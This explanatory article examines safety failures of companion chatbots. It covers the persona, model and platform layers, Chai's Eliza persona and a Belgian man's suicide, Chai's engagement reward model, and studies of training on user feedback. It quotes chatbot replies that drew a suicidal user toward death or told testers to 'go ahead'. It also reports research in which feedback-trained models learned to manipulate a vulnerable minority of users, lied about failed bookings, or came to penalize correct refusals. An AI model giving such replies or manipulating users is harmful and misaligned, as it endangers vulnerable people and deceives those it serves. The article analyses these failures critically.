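# Safety failures of engagement-optimized personas on companion chatbot platforms

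## How a companion chatbot is built and where it can fail

A companion chatbot is one that people use mainly for an ongoing personal relationship, in which it acts as a friend, partner or confidant. The companies that run these apps are called platforms, and Chai, Replika and Character.AI are among the best known. Each offers one or more personas, which are characters with a name, a history and a manner of speaking. The apps make money when users keep talking and coming back.

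Concern about their safety grew out of a few cases. Relatives of a Belgian man and of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, blamed companion chatbots after each of them died by suicide. Replika's sudden removal of sexual role-play in 2023 distressed many of its users. In cases like these it is hard to tell from outside what went wrong, because three layers shape every reply:

- the persona, which sets who is supposedly speaking;
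- the underlying model, the language model that writes the words of every persona on the platform, together with its training and any second model that picks among its replies;
- the platform, which chooses the model, sets the rules and runs the safeguards around it, such as content filters, crisis messages and age checks.

### How many people use them

Character.AI sought bankruptcy protection in October 2026 but is still operating. It has about 12 million monthly users, who spend an average of 120 minutes a day on it, according to Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026). A coalition of US states told the court in November that the platform has more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them with a declared age under 18.

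The 2.1 million figure counts registered accounts, not individual teenagers. It may also miss children who lied about their age, since Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* (2025) reports that its testers got past age gates easily. According to the Kentucky Attorney General's complaint against Character.AI, the company announced that it would remove open-ended chat for under-18s from 24 November 2025, so some of those teenagers may no longer be chatting.

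Estimates of how many people use chatbots for companionship vary widely with the survey question. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 4% of US adults said in February 2026 that they use chatbots for this purpose. Among 13- to 17-year-olds, 72% had interacted with an AI companion at some point and 13% did so daily, according to CSBA's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*, which summarises a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media. But only 16% of teenagers in Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) had used a chatbot for casual conversation. Newsday reported a poll in which almost 40% of adults under 50 fell into a broader category that included using any AI system for entertainment or relationship advice. The low figures probably miss people who think of their chats as games or stories, and the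 high ones include many people who have no lasting relationship with a persona.

### From message to reply

A language model retains nothing between replies. Anything a persona seems to know about a user must be in the text the app sends the model, so the app starts each reply by assembling that text.

The model's input begins with the character card, a short text that defines the persona. The cards that Liao, Li and colleagues wrote for a safety test in *CompanionSafe* (2026) have three fields: a name, a description of who the character is and how it relates to the user, and a personality that covers temperament and style of speech. The recent conversation comes next. The model can take in only a limited amount of text, so older messages eventually drop out, and many apps compensate by keeping a separate store of memories. *Beyond Her* (2026) describes a role-play companion, made for research,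 that combines a long-term memory for each persona with retrieval, in which software searches stored text for passages relevant to the new message and adds them to the input. AI Engineer's *Conversational AI and interactive entertainment* describes a related Character.AI feature, Lorebook, which lets character writers attach places and backstories that carry across chats.

The model can take account of suicidal thoughts a user mentioned three weeks ago only if the software saved that message and retrieved it. An app may retain details of a persona's invented childhood more reliably than a user's warning signs.

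The underlying model, which may come from another company, then writes a reply. In August 2024, Character.AI announced that it would make more use of other companies' models and put more of its effort into post-training, which adapts an already trained model to a purpose (statement reproduced in Willison, 2024). By 2025, its chief executive was naming DeepSeek and Meta's Llama as examples, according to Futurism's *Billion-Dollar AI Company Gives Up on AGI*. One company may therefore do the safety training and another the later role-play training, which can weaken the safety training.

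Some platforms generate several candidate replies, score them against a chosen goal using a second model, called a reward model, and use the scores to choose which reply to send. Chai has used this method to lengthen conversations.

The last part of the system is its filters. A filter may look for forbidden words, or it may be a guard model, which reads the conversation and flags unsafe messages. The app can then block the reply, ask for another, or add a crisis message. Guard models miss some kinds of harm. Liao and colleagues trained one on failures from their test and compared it with existing ones, using a score from 0 to 100 that penalises missed cases and false alarms and counts every category of harm equally. Their model scored 68.31, about 31 points above a general-purpose guard model given the same safety policy. The existing models often missed harms such as manipulation and control,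 which seldom involve a forbidden word.

### One message, three layers

In an invented case, Dana has talked every night for two months with Elias, a romantic persona. One evening she writes that she is tired of everything, that nobody would notice if she were gone, and that she only wants to be with him.

Elias's card affects how he responds to Dana's despair. If it describes him as jealous and needing Dana more than anyone alive, and forbids him to admit that he is a machine, a reply in character will tend to draw her closer and treat her despair as a declaration of love. A different card could keep him just as affectionate but specify that he cares about her friends and drops the role when she is in danger.

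The model can respond well even with the bad card. Good safety training would lead it to treat "gone" as a possible reference to suicide, ask her about it directly, and break character by speaking openly as a machine and directing her to people who can help. A badly trained model would continue the scene and might tell her that they will soon be together, which fits the romance but is dangerous in her situation. Mirroring, the habit of repeating or affirming what a user has said, would do less obvious harm, since the reply could agree that nobody would notice.

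The platform can still intervene after the model writes a reply. A guard model that reads the whole conversation could hold back the reply and show Dana a crisis line, and a human team could review the flagged chat. A filter designed for sexual content would let the same reply through. Some protection is clumsy: the app cuts off the conversation with a notice about its rules and offers her no other help. If the app's marketing system sends her a notification an hour later, in Elias's voice, saying that he misses her, the platform has made matters worse with a message the chat filter may never have checked.

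### Where engagement optimization enters

Engagement optimization means choosing models, replies or features because they make users talk longer or return more often. It isn't inherently harmful, since people also talk longer to a persona that is funny or remembers what they said. But an enjoyable evening and three hours of crisis can produce the same number of messages, so a company that optimizes only for message count may reward both.

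Engagement optimization can enter a persona through its wording. A greeting that ends on a cliffhanger invites an answer, and a character who is hurt whenever the user leaves gives the user a reason to stay. Different platforms have different people writing these lines. Replika supplies the companion and lets the user adjust it. Chai has let users create chatbots since its launch in 2022, according to Chai Research, the company behind it. Character.AI users also write characters that others can find and talk to. A user who writes a possessive boyfriend may have no commercial motive, but the platform decides whether others can see him, how high he ranks in a search and which model plays him. The persona layer therefore remains within the company's control even when users write the personas.

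In the model layer, engagement enters through the training signal, the measure used to rate one reply above another. When the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz invested in Character.AI in 2023, its partner Sarah Wang praised companies that improve their product by "connecting user engagement back into their underlying model", a phrase Futurism later quoted. Companies can also use engagement to decide which model to keep. According to the AI engineering publication Latent Space, Chai deploys more than 100 models a week and has cut its live comparisons, in which different users get different models, from three or four weeks to three or four hours. A test that short can measure whether people keep chatting, but not whether they are worse off a month later.

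At the platform layer, companies encourage engagement with notifications, streaks, and paid features that unlock intimacy or better memory, all methods familiar from other apps. The same pressure for engagement works against safeguards, because crisis messages interrupt conversations and age checks turn away customers.

### A test of contribution

To work out what each layer contributed, one can ask a single question: would the harmful reply have been less likely if this layer alone had been different? For the model, the comparison is

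contribution of the model = P(harmful reply | persona, model, platform) − P(harmful reply | persona, other model, platform)

where P is a probability and everything but the model stays fixed. The persona and the platform each get the same treatment.

Liao and colleagues come close to running this test for the model. They wrote 1,300 settings, each with a simulated user, a matching character card and a scenario, and gave the same settings to ten models. A second language model played the user and tried to elicit a particular kind of harmful reply. The model under test saw only the card and the dialogue. Averaged over conversations of one, three, five and seven turns, the share of unsafe conversations ranged from 3.80% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 43.18% for Qwen3-32B, a more than tenfold difference between models given the same cards. The average across all ten models also rose with conversation length,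 from 9.80% at one turn to 28.14% at seven.

These failure rates don't represent real users, because the study selected the simulated user that drew out the most failures. The conversations also diverged as the models gave different answers. The study didn't test the same user and scenario with different persona cards, so it doesn't show how much the persona contributed to the failures.

The test also has limits. Its answer depends on the alternative used for comparison, since nearly any model looks bad beside a perfect one. The contributions also do not add up to 100%. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model writes a dangerous answer to Dana in 40 of 100 tries and the filter stops half, so 20 reach her. If a safer model wrote only 4, the same filter would let 2 through. If the old model stayed but the filter stopped nine in ten, 4 would get through. The first change prevents 18 dangerous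 replies and the second 16, which add up to more than the original 20. Either change would have prevented most of the harm, so it makes little sense to argue over whether the model or the filter "really" caused it. Conversely, if both the card and the training push towards constant agreement, changing only one may achieve very little, and the test will understate the effect of each.

### What different kinds of evidence can support

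Outsiders can seldom run this test on the conversation they care about. They have to rely on evidence collected for other purposes.

Kentucky's attorney general alleges that Character.AI's chatbots "preyed on children and led them into self-harm", and several families have made similar claims about their own children. These allegations are one side's unproven account. Character.AI and Google agreed in early 2026 to settle several of the family lawsuits, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. A settlement ends a case without a trial verdict on who caused what. Lawsuits can still be useful because they can force a company to hand over internal documents.

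A published chat log, if genuine, establishes which words reached the user and that no filter stopped them. It usually lacks the character card, the memories the app retrieved and the model version, which are needed to determine how much each layer of the system contributed to the failure. The person who publishes the log also chooses which passages to include.

Company statements are good evidence of what a company claims to have done, particularly when they give a date or describe a feature that others can check. They are weaker evidence when they offer only general assurances, such as the chief executive's remark in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (Character.AI Team, 2026) that user safety "has remained a priority".

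A reporter's test shows that a failure was possible when the test was run. After the Setzer family's lawsuit, Futurism's reporters found Character.AI personas that acted as adults grooming children and were accessible to minors. This is direct evidence of a gap in the platform's screening, but it does not establish how often ordinary users met such personas. A tester who keeps pushing until a chatbot gives way learns only that failure is possible. Stopping after one question may miss failures that appear later in a conversation. In Liao and colleagues' study, only about 16% of the seven-turn conversations that went wrong did so at the first reply.

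Controlled studies can compare rates because the researchers change one thing at a time, but this control makes the studies less realistic. The simulated users in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) came from descriptions that language models drafted and a clinical psychologist selected. *Beyond Her* used real participants on an imitation platform because its researchers could not instrument Character.AI. Of 102 participants, 93 rated the experience at least as good as they had expected, which is somewhat reassuring, but the imitation may still behave differently from Character.AI.

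None of this evidence, by itself, shows that a chatbot caused a death. Even when a chatbot gave an unsafe reply to someone who later died, that person may have sought out a companion because they were already in despair. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) faces a milder version of this problem. It reports that 54% of children who use AI daily feel lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who use it rarely or never, but cautions that one survey cannot determine whether AI use leads to loneliness or loneliness to AI use. For a single death, there is no comparison group. Showing that the reply caused it would require knowing that the person would have lived if the reply had been different, and illness, family, school and access to help all bear on that. The reply can still be judged without settling whether it caused a death, because a persona that encourages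 a suicidal user has failed even if the user closes the app and calls a friend.

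## Chai and the death of a Belgian man in 2023

The Belgian case became public on 28 March 2023, when La Libre published *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza, my husband would still be here* (2023), an interview with the man's widow. He had died by suicide a few weeks earlier, after talking for six weeks with Eliza, a persona on the Chai app. The newspaper called the couple Claire and Pierre to protect their two young children. After Pierre's death, Claire found the conversations saved on his computer and phone and let the journalists read them.

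Pierre was in his thirties and worked as a health researcher. According to Claire, his troubles began about two years before the interview. He had started a doctorate but, disappointed by a publication, set the thesis aside. He began reading about the climate, which became what she called an obsession. He withdrew from his family. He stopped believing that people could halt global warming, placed his hopes in technology and artificial intelligence, and became very religious.

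Claire also described a difficult period about a year earlier, well before he found Eliza, when she pushed him to go to a hospital emergency department. The psychiatrist on duty saw no reason to keep him there or prescribe treatment. De Standaard's *Chatbot encourages Belgian to commit suicide* (2023) also mentions a history of psychological difficulties. La Libre gave no diagnosis. Pierre was therefore already unwell, or close to it, when he started using the app, and he saw artificial intelligence as a possible saviour. His condition and beliefs make it harder to blame the chatbot for his despair, but they also made him a user whom constant agreement could hurt.

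### What the logs show and what Claire concluded

The conversations began with overpopulation, the limits of economic growth and what new technology could do about them. La Libre's journalists, who had access to the logs, found that Eliza had an answer to every question and almost always went along with Pierre's reasoning. They wrote that it never contradicted him and seemed to push him further into his worries. The behavior they describe is mirroring, though outsiders can't check their summary against the full logs.

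The excerpts that La Libre printed are firmer evidence. When Pierre worried about what would become of his wife and children, Eliza answered, "They are dead." Of Claire, it said, "I feel that you love me more than her." It later told him that it would stay with him forever and that they would live together "as one person, in paradise".

In the last exchange, Eliza asked Pierre why, if he wanted to die, he had not done it sooner. He said he had once been suicidal after a Bible verse he took as a sign from Eliza. Eliza asked whether he still wanted to join it, and he said yes. He then asked for a hug, and the log ends after Eliza agreed. The bot did not suggest during this exchange that he talk to another person, and no crisis message appears in it. If the log is genuine, the persona carried on a romance with a man who had told it he wanted to die.

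Some later reports claimed more than the published excerpts show. Claire told La Libre that Pierre had offered to sacrifice himself if Eliza would look after the planet and save humanity, but the newspaper didn't print Eliza's answer. De Standaard wrote that the chatbot "seemed to encourage him". The Markup's *In AI We (Don't) Trust* presents the line about paradise as a reply to suicidal thoughts, whereas La Libre places it shortly after the question about whom he loved more. La Libre printed no dates for the messages, so readers cannot tell how long before his death Pierre received any of them.

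Belga's *'We will live as one in heaven'* reports that Claire concluded her husband would still be alive without Eliza, even though she had worried about his mental state before the conversations began. It also reports that the psychiatrist who treated him agreed with her. Both knew Pierre, which gives their opinion some weight, but no one can confirm it from the logs.

Mieke De Ketelaere, an engineer who teaches at Vlerick Business School in Belgium, had put the family in touch with the newspaper and also read exchanges between Pierre and Eliza. She told Lovens (2023), in the interview *Launching chatbots without having first tested the effects is not normal*, that the conversation went on as if nothing had happened after the word suicide came up, and that Eliza had told Pierre to separate his mind from his body.

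De Ketelaere also believed that someone was amusing themselves at Pierre's expense through the chatbot. She pointed to replies that sounded too human, with exclamations such as "Oh, God no…", and to the creators' ability to import pieces of human dialogue into the bot. But she had learned that the creators were not allowed to type replies in real time. A language model trained on fiction can produce such exclamations without help, so the style of the replies is not enough to support her theory.

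### Which Eliza, and which model

Vice's Motherboard report *'He Would Still Be Here'* (2023) describes Chai as an app with the slogan "Chat with AI bots" and characters such as "possessive girlfriend" and "rockstar boyfriend". Chai did not market itself as mental health care. Users who built their own bots chose the first message, gave the bot facts to remember and wrote a prompt to shape its conversations.

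Eliza was the app's default bot. It shares its name with ELIZA, a program that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum built in the 1960s, which turned users' words back on them and which some people credited with understanding. When Vice's reporters searched the app for the name, they also found several Elizas made by users, each with a different personality. It is unclear from press reports which one Pierre used, and therefore whether Chai had chosen the persona as its default or had hosted a character card written by another user. Without the card, nobody outside the company can tell whether someone had instructed Eliza to act jealous or whether the model began to act that way during six weeks of intimate conversation.

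The underlying model, GPT-J, is easier to identify, although early coverage confused it with ChatGPT. La Libre's article said Eliza used ChatGPT technology, and The Brussels Times' *Belgian man dies by suicide following exchanges with ChatGPT* (2023) made the same mistake in its headline but correctly named GPT-J in its text. GPT-J is an open-source language model from the research group EleutherAI. Its only connection to ChatGPT is that it is an alternative to the family of models developed by OpenAI, ChatGPT's maker.

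Chai had changed GPT-J considerably. The company's researchers later described the model behind all its chatbots as the 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-J, further trained on novels and other literature. That training text would have included many scenes in which lovers promise to be together after death. Chai's co-founder Thomas Rialan told Vice that it would be wrong to blame EleutherAI, because "all the optimisation towards being more emotional, fun and engaging" was Chai's own work. In defending EleutherAI, he also acknowledged that Chai had deliberately made the model more emotional. It isn't clear from the published logs whether Chai's reward model selected any of Eliza's messages to Pierre.

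### The helpline text and the reporters' tests

Chai responded by adding a short text beneath messages on dangerous subjects. It gave La Libre the wording, which The Markup quotes in English as "If you have suicidal thoughts, do not hesitate to seek help." Chai's other co-founder, William Beauchamp, told Vice that the team had "worked around the clock" on the feature after hearing of the death, and compared it to the notices on Twitter and Instagram. Rialan sent De Standaard a screenshot as proof that the warnings had been appearing "since Monday". Judging by the articles' dates, that must mean 27 March, the day before La Libre published its article.

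Before that, reporters at De Standaard had tested the app by creating a bot called Shirley and posing as a depressed person. Shirley tried a few times to cheer them up, then itself raised the idea of suicide. When they asked whether it thought they should kill themselves, it told them to go ahead if they wanted to die. No warning appeared. The app did have a filter for sexually explicit content, which users could switch off. It also allowed 70 free messages a day and repeatedly prompted the reporters to buy a subscription at 14 euros a month.

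Shirley, a persona the reporters had made themselves on the same app, also responded dangerously to a user who talked of dying, so the failure was not limited to Eliza. This suggests that the cause was the model the two personas shared and the missing safeguard. It is weak evidence, because the newspaper didn't publish Shirley's character card and the reporters partly steered the conversation.

Vice published its article after the fix, on 30 March according to AlterNet's *Widow says AI chatbot encouraged husband to commit suicide* (2023). Beauchamp had sent Vice a picture of the new feature, in which a user asked a bot called Emiko what it thought of suicide and the reply came with a hotline. Vice's reporters still obtained very harmful content about suicide from the app. Their article is inconsistent about how much prompting this took. Its opening refers to "very little prompting", but a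 later passage explains that they had explicitly asked the bot to help the user die.

Even the more demanding version is a serious failure, since a person in crisis might make that request. It also shows the weakness of Chai's remedy, which adds a notice under a message but leaves the message in place. If the feature had existed during Pierre's last conversation and had recognised the danger, he would have seen a suggestion to seek help directly below a question about whether he still wanted to join Eliza. That might have helped, but he would still have been reading an invitation to die from a persona he trusted.

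### Chai's safety framework

In June 2023 Chai published a fuller account of its protections. *The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework*, by Lu, Korshuk and colleagues, focuses on screening personas before other users can reach them. A user creates a persona by choosing keywords such as "bubbly" or "intelligent", a name and a picture. Chai's software then feeds thousands of logged conversations to the new persona and samples its replies. An automatic classifier scores those replies for safety, and Chai discards the persona if the results suggest that it is not safe enough.

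This could catch a persona whose card makes it cruel or violent. It might have stopped Shirley if the logged conversations included desperate users and the classifier recognised "go ahead" as a dangerous answer to them. The paper doesn't report the classifier's error rate or how many personas it rejected, so the likelihood that it would have stopped Shirley is unknown.

The screening is much less suited to cases like Pierre's. If the underlying model tends to answer suicidal users badly, it will do so under nearly every persona, and Chai would have to discard almost all of them or accept the flaw. Lu and colleagues add that Chai separately trains its base model to give safe responses, but they report no test of how the model answers someone who is suicidal.

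Replaying old logs also misses how a relationship develops. It tests how a new persona would continue a past conversation, but not how the persona's own replies would influence a vulnerable person over six weeks, as Eliza's did. Many of the replies that mattered in Pierre's case look harmless when a classifier evaluates them individually. For example, "Certainly" is a kind answer to someone who asks for a hug, and is disturbing only when read with the lines before it.

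Once a persona is public, the framework relies on Chai's records. The company stores every conversation, reviews some of them periodically and can examine the full exchange if a user flags a reply. Pierre was unlikely to flag a bot that he treated as a confidante. The paper describes no check that would stop a dangerous reply during a conversation, and it doesn't mention the helpline text that Chai had introduced three months earlier. Chai could use the stored logs to replay Pierre's conversation with a different card or a safer model and see whether the answers changed, but the paper reports no such experiment.

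To show that its measures worked, Chai used a single number:

safety score = (words in the day's conversations that are on a list of unsafe words) ÷ (all words in the day's conversations)

The list covers hate speech, self-harm, sexual content and violence, and a lower score is supposed to mean a safer platform. Lu and colleagues report significant improvements after major updates in June 2022, October 2022 and March 2023, and conclude that the model is safe to deploy.

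The score can't support that conclusion. "We will live together, as one person, in paradise" probably contains no word on such a list, so it would count as perfectly safe, while a reply that asked Pierre plainly whether he was thinking of suicide would make the score worse. A single disastrous conversation would also barely change the average. By the paper's figures, the platform carried about 2 million conversations a day of about 500 words each, or a billion words. If every word of one conversation were on the list, the score would rise by 500 in a billion, or 0.00005 of a percentage point. Two of the three updates almost certainly came before Pierre met Eliza, so the score had already improved twice before the app failed him.

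### What Chai told a regulator in 2025

Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, later obtained more detailed answers from the company. *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, published in March 2026, covers July to September 2025 and lists Chai among the services that did not direct users to help when they detected self-harm in a user's message. Chai had announced a crisis message for this purpose two and a half years before the period covered.

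According to the same report, Chai told eSafety that when its classifiers detected an intention to self-harm, a different model took over the reply and provided "resources and de-escalation". eSafety does not explain how this fits with its finding, and it did not run technical tests to check the companies' answers. If the replacement model works as Chai described, it is a better design than the 2023 notice, because the user no longer receives the persona's answer.

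Chai's other answers suggest uneven coverage. On 22% of its models, it used no tools to check users' messages for self-harm. For one model, it relied on an outside partner that checked users' messages but not the model's replies. It had the equivalent of 6.5 people working on safety, including some engineers who spent at most 40% of their time on it. Over the three months, it confirmed 28 user reports about self-harm worldwide. That number may be low more because users seldom report a companion than because self-harm seldom comes up.

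In a July 2026 press release, issued while Apple was reviewing the app for the App Store, Chai AI (2026) announced "an entirely new AI governance system" and described how its staff probe the live app for ways around its safeguards. Beauchamp called the new version the safest the company had released. The press release includes no test results. It describes a team of about 15 people working from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. on a Saturday to ship the system as fast as possible.

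## How Chai trained its chatbots to keep users talking

In March 2023, the month the Belgian case became public, Chai's researchers published *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023), which describes how they got users to talk to their chatbots for longer. They wrote that language models produce fluent replies that don't always hold a user's interest. The usual remedy was to pay people to rank replies and train the model on the rankings. Chai's team thought this was slow and expensive, and doubted that hired annotators could easily judge how engaging a reply was, so they used the behavior of the app's own users instead.

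### Training the chatbot and the reward model

The team fine-tuned the underlying model, GPT-J, on fiction because standard conversation datasets made the replies bland. They describe no safety training at this stage.

They then needed examples of engaging and unengaging replies. Chai's logs contained three useful signals: whether the user kept writing, whether the user pressed a button to get a different reply, and how many stars out of four the user gave when the app asked for a rating, which it did for 5% of replies. The decision to keep writing feeds directly into the paper's main measure, mean conversation length (MCL):

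MCL = (total number of user messages in all conversations) ÷ (number of conversations)

Three conversations with 4, 6 and 20 user messages, for example, have an MCL of 10.

To turn the logs into training data, the team assumed that the last few replies before a user left were the dull ones. Let L be the number of chatbot replies in a conversation and K the number of user messages that must follow a reply for it to count as engaging. The label y is 1 for an engaging reply and 0 for an unengaging one. The printed rule is:

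y = 1 for replies 1 to L − K + 1

y = 0 for replies L − K + 1 to L

Reply L − K + 1 appears on both lines of the formula, which puts it in both classes. This is probably an error. According to the paper's text, a reply is engaging only if at least K user messages follow it, so the first line should stop at L − K.

The labelled replies trained the reward model, which estimates the probability that a reply is engaging, given the conversation before it:

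R(rᵢ) = P(yᵢ = 1 | rᵢ, u₁, …, uᵢ, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁)

Here rᵢ is the chatbot's i-th reply and u₁ to uᵢ are the user's messages up to that point. The team built most of its reward models on GPT-2, an older language model from OpenAI. The smallest version has 124 million parameters, about a fiftieth the size of GPT-J. In practice, the reward models received only the last 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) of the conversation, because the team found that longer extracts did not improve the results. If a user had mentioned suicide the day before, or even a few long messages earlier, the reward model would have scored the next reply without that information.

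When a user sent a message, GPT-J generated N candidate replies and the app sent the one with the highest score:

reply sent = argmax R(r), over the candidates r¹, r², …, rᴺ

This is best-of-N selection, and Chai's default was N = 4. In tests, eight candidates lengthened conversations by a further 6.9% and sixteen by 13.6%, but each doubling doubled the cost of generating replies. An artificial one-second delay shortened conversations by 3%.

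The reward model selects among GPT-J's replies without changing GPT-J, so it can only favor replies that GPT-J would sometimes write anyway. But the same reward model selects replies for every persona on the platform, whether the user is talking to a gentle friend or a possessive girlfriend.

### What happens to a reply that ends the conversation

Take a conversation with ten replies and K = 2. Two user messages follow reply 8, so the rule labels it engaging. Only one follows reply 9 and none follows reply 10, so both count as unengaging. (Read literally, the printed formula also labels reply 9 engaging.)

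Suppose the user is in despair. In reply 8, the persona begs her to stay and talk. In reply 9, it urges her to call her sister, and she writes that she will. In reply 10, it says it is glad, and she closes the app. The rule rewards reply 8 and penalizes replies 9 and 10, even though those two helped her turn to another person.

The effect would carry over to other users. Suppose another person writes the same thing and GPT-J produces four candidate replies, which the reward model scores at 0.93, 0.90, 0.88 and 0.71. If the reply that sends the user to a relative scores lowest, the app discards it.

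This is an inference from the labelling rule. Irvine and colleagues don't discuss users in distress and report no such case. But the inference fits Chai's own description of the method. In a blog post, the company says it looked for signs that a response was bad, the first being whether the model sent "a message which resulted in the end of a conversation". It counted about 6 million of these signals a day. The list also includes replies that users regenerated or edited. A user who wants the romance to continue may well press the retry button when a persona breaks character, which would count against that reply a second time.

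The effect might be weak. The rule doesn't penalize concern in itself, because a direct question about suicide invites an answer and would often get a good label. Some users would also keep chatting after the persona had told them to call someone. The labels are also noisy, because people stop writing for unrelated reasons, such as falling asleep or reaching the app's daily limit on free messages. With millions of examples, this noise matters little for common kinds of reply. Replies to suicidal users are much rarer, so the reward model may have learned little that is specific to them.

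Irvine and colleagues state that they released their models, code and data. An outside researcher could therefore give the reward model a conversation with a suicidal user and test whether it scores replies that ask the user to keep talking higher than paired replies that direct the user to help.

### The live tests

Chai tested its reward models on its own users. In the standard test, the team assigned separate groups of new and existing users to the same chatbot with or without a reward model, then tracked them for twelve hours, or longer if a group had produced fewer than 20,000 sessions. For promising reward models, the team ran a second test on new users, with at least 10,000 in each group, and counted how many were still active over the next thirty days. They compared groups only within the same test because the app and its users changed from month to month.

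Chai trained a reward model on 12 million labelled replies to predict whether a conversation would continue. Using this model raised mean conversation length by 50.9% (±1.7 points), while a model trained on the same amount of data on retries raised it by 20.6%. Each tenfold increase in training data added about 11 points, with no sign of levelling off.

The abstract claims a gain of up to 70%, which is higher than any result in the text. The paper doesn't explain this figure, but it may come from combining the 51% gain with the further 13.6% from sixteen candidates, which would give about 71%.

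Star ratings were much less useful. Reward models trained to predict whether a reply would get at least two or at least three stars lengthened conversations by 8.7% and 9.8%, respectively. A model trained to predict four stars, the top rating, lengthened them by only 1.2%, within the margin of error. Users gave four stars to 84% of the replies they rated, so a top rating carried little information.

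The thirty-day test compared three targets for the reward model. All the gains are relative to the same chatbot without one.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | +12.1% (± 4.4) |
| The user does not retry the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% (± 4.5) |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% (± 4.5) |

In a hypothetical example where 10 of every 100 new users would otherwise still be active on day 30, a 30% gain would raise that number to 13.

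The training target that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least. Training chatbots to avoid replies that users rejected barely lengthened conversations, but it brought back twice as many extra users as that target did. Three results can't establish a general rule, and the margins are too wide to rank the last two targets, but the results are evidence against assuming that users value longer conversations more. They also suggest that Chai could have accepted somewhat shorter conversations without losing users. Chai Research's timeline of its technology nevertheless lists both longer sessions and fewer retries as goals of a larger reward model deployed in June 2023.

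Mean conversation length also leaves out the heaviest use, because Irvine and colleagues counted only conversations of up to 100 messages. On 25 October 2022, half of the 531,044 conversations on the platform had ten messages or fewer, while 1.2%, or more than 6,000, ran past 500. The cutoff is statistically sensible, since a few very long conversations can skew a mean, but it excludes the users most likely to have become dependent on a persona.

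The paper reads like a draft. It still contains a note to "add a line here discussing hypothesis why", one table appears twice, and some results are missing. For example, the gain from choosing K = 2 is given as "X%". These lapses don't undermine the main results, but they make it harder to check how the team arrived at its final design.

More seriously, the researchers tracked conversation length, retries, stars and retention, but did not measure safety. If the reward model had made replies to suicidal users worse, none of these measures would necessarily have fallen, and conversation length might have risen.

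### Does training on user behavior cause harm?

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cited Chai's paper as an example of existing practice and tested what such training could do. The researchers took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained model from Meta, and retrained it over several rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. In one setting, a user told a chatbot therapist about a temptation such as drug use or theft, and gave a thumbs-up if the chatbot encouraged it. The model gave sound advice at first, but within a few rounds it was encouraging the harmful behavior.

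To make the users more realistic, the researchers then had only 2% of them reward harmful encouragement, and described those users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to give that group harmful encouragement and everyone else proper advice. A company that averaged its safety measure over all conversations, as Chai did with its count of unsafe words, would probably miss this.

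Mixing ordinary safety data into the training data did little to prevent the behavior, even when it made up three quarters of the total. Using another model to remove harmful examples helped in some settings, but in a travel-booking task the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and started talking users out of booking at all. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change in the harmful models.

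The study has an obvious weakness as evidence about Chai, since the researchers simulated users who rewarded harm and the model learned to supply it. They argue that a small minority of real users plausibly behave this way. But they used ratings rather than conversation length, and their training changed the model itself, whereas best-of-N selection only picks among its replies. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) found a similar pattern outside companionship: models trained to win over audiences in sales, elections and social media became less honest, even when explicitly told to be truthful.

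In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained a reward model to predict when users of the Meta AI chatbot would give a reply a heart. Users did this for about one message in a thousand. The researchers combined this reward model with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, then tested the resulting models on real users. The version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them. The biggest increases came in role-play, relationship support and companionship, the uses companion platforms specialize in.

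Heart scores were negatively correlated with safety scores. The heart model sometimes penalized correct refusals, because users seldom reward a chatbot for turning them down. Filtering such cases out of the training data helped only slightly. Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to limit this tendency, but safety scores still dropped somewhat.

The chatbot trained on hearts learned to say goodbye more often, because people tend to give a heart at the end of a pleasant chat. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the model asked about half as many follow-up questions. In one published example, the heart model scored a reply that offered an unhappy user a list of resources above one that asked what was wrong. Chai's rule would probably have favored the question. Both companies trained on what users did, but their different signals pushed the chatbots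 in opposite directions.

The closest comparison with Chai's method is from Slingshot AI, which makes a mental health chatbot called Ash. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict 39 aspects of user behavior, such as agreeing with the chatbot, gaining an insight or returning days later. They then ran best-of-N selection with different combinations of these predictions as the reward. Each version continued the same 1,500 real conversations with a simulated user, and a separate model predicted whether that user would come back.

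Rewarding agreement alone achieved 95% of the predicted retention gain from the company's preferred mixture of 26 signals. Users showed fewer signs of distress when the researchers rewarded agreement and other expressions of warmth towards the chatbot, but they also wrote shorter messages. Zhu and colleagues concluded that users were disclosing less, not feeling better. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models optimized for well-being, offers a general explanation: companies can easily measure whether a reply pleases someone in the moment, but they rarely measure how that person is doing later.

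By contrast, rewarding long messages from the user raised signs of distress by 2.4 percentage points and made users brood more, while predicted retention fell by about one point. The amount people write may therefore not be a reliable sign that they are enjoying themselves. This isn't a direct test of Chai's reward, which depended on the number of messages rather than their length.

The mixture of 26 signals did better, leaving distress about the same. When the company trained a model on the mixture and released it to users, retention and signs of therapeutic progress improved. Optimizing for retention can therefore be compatible with looking after users, at least when other goals constrain it. However, the company was testing its own product, used language models to judge most of the behavior, and did not measure users' symptoms in these tests.

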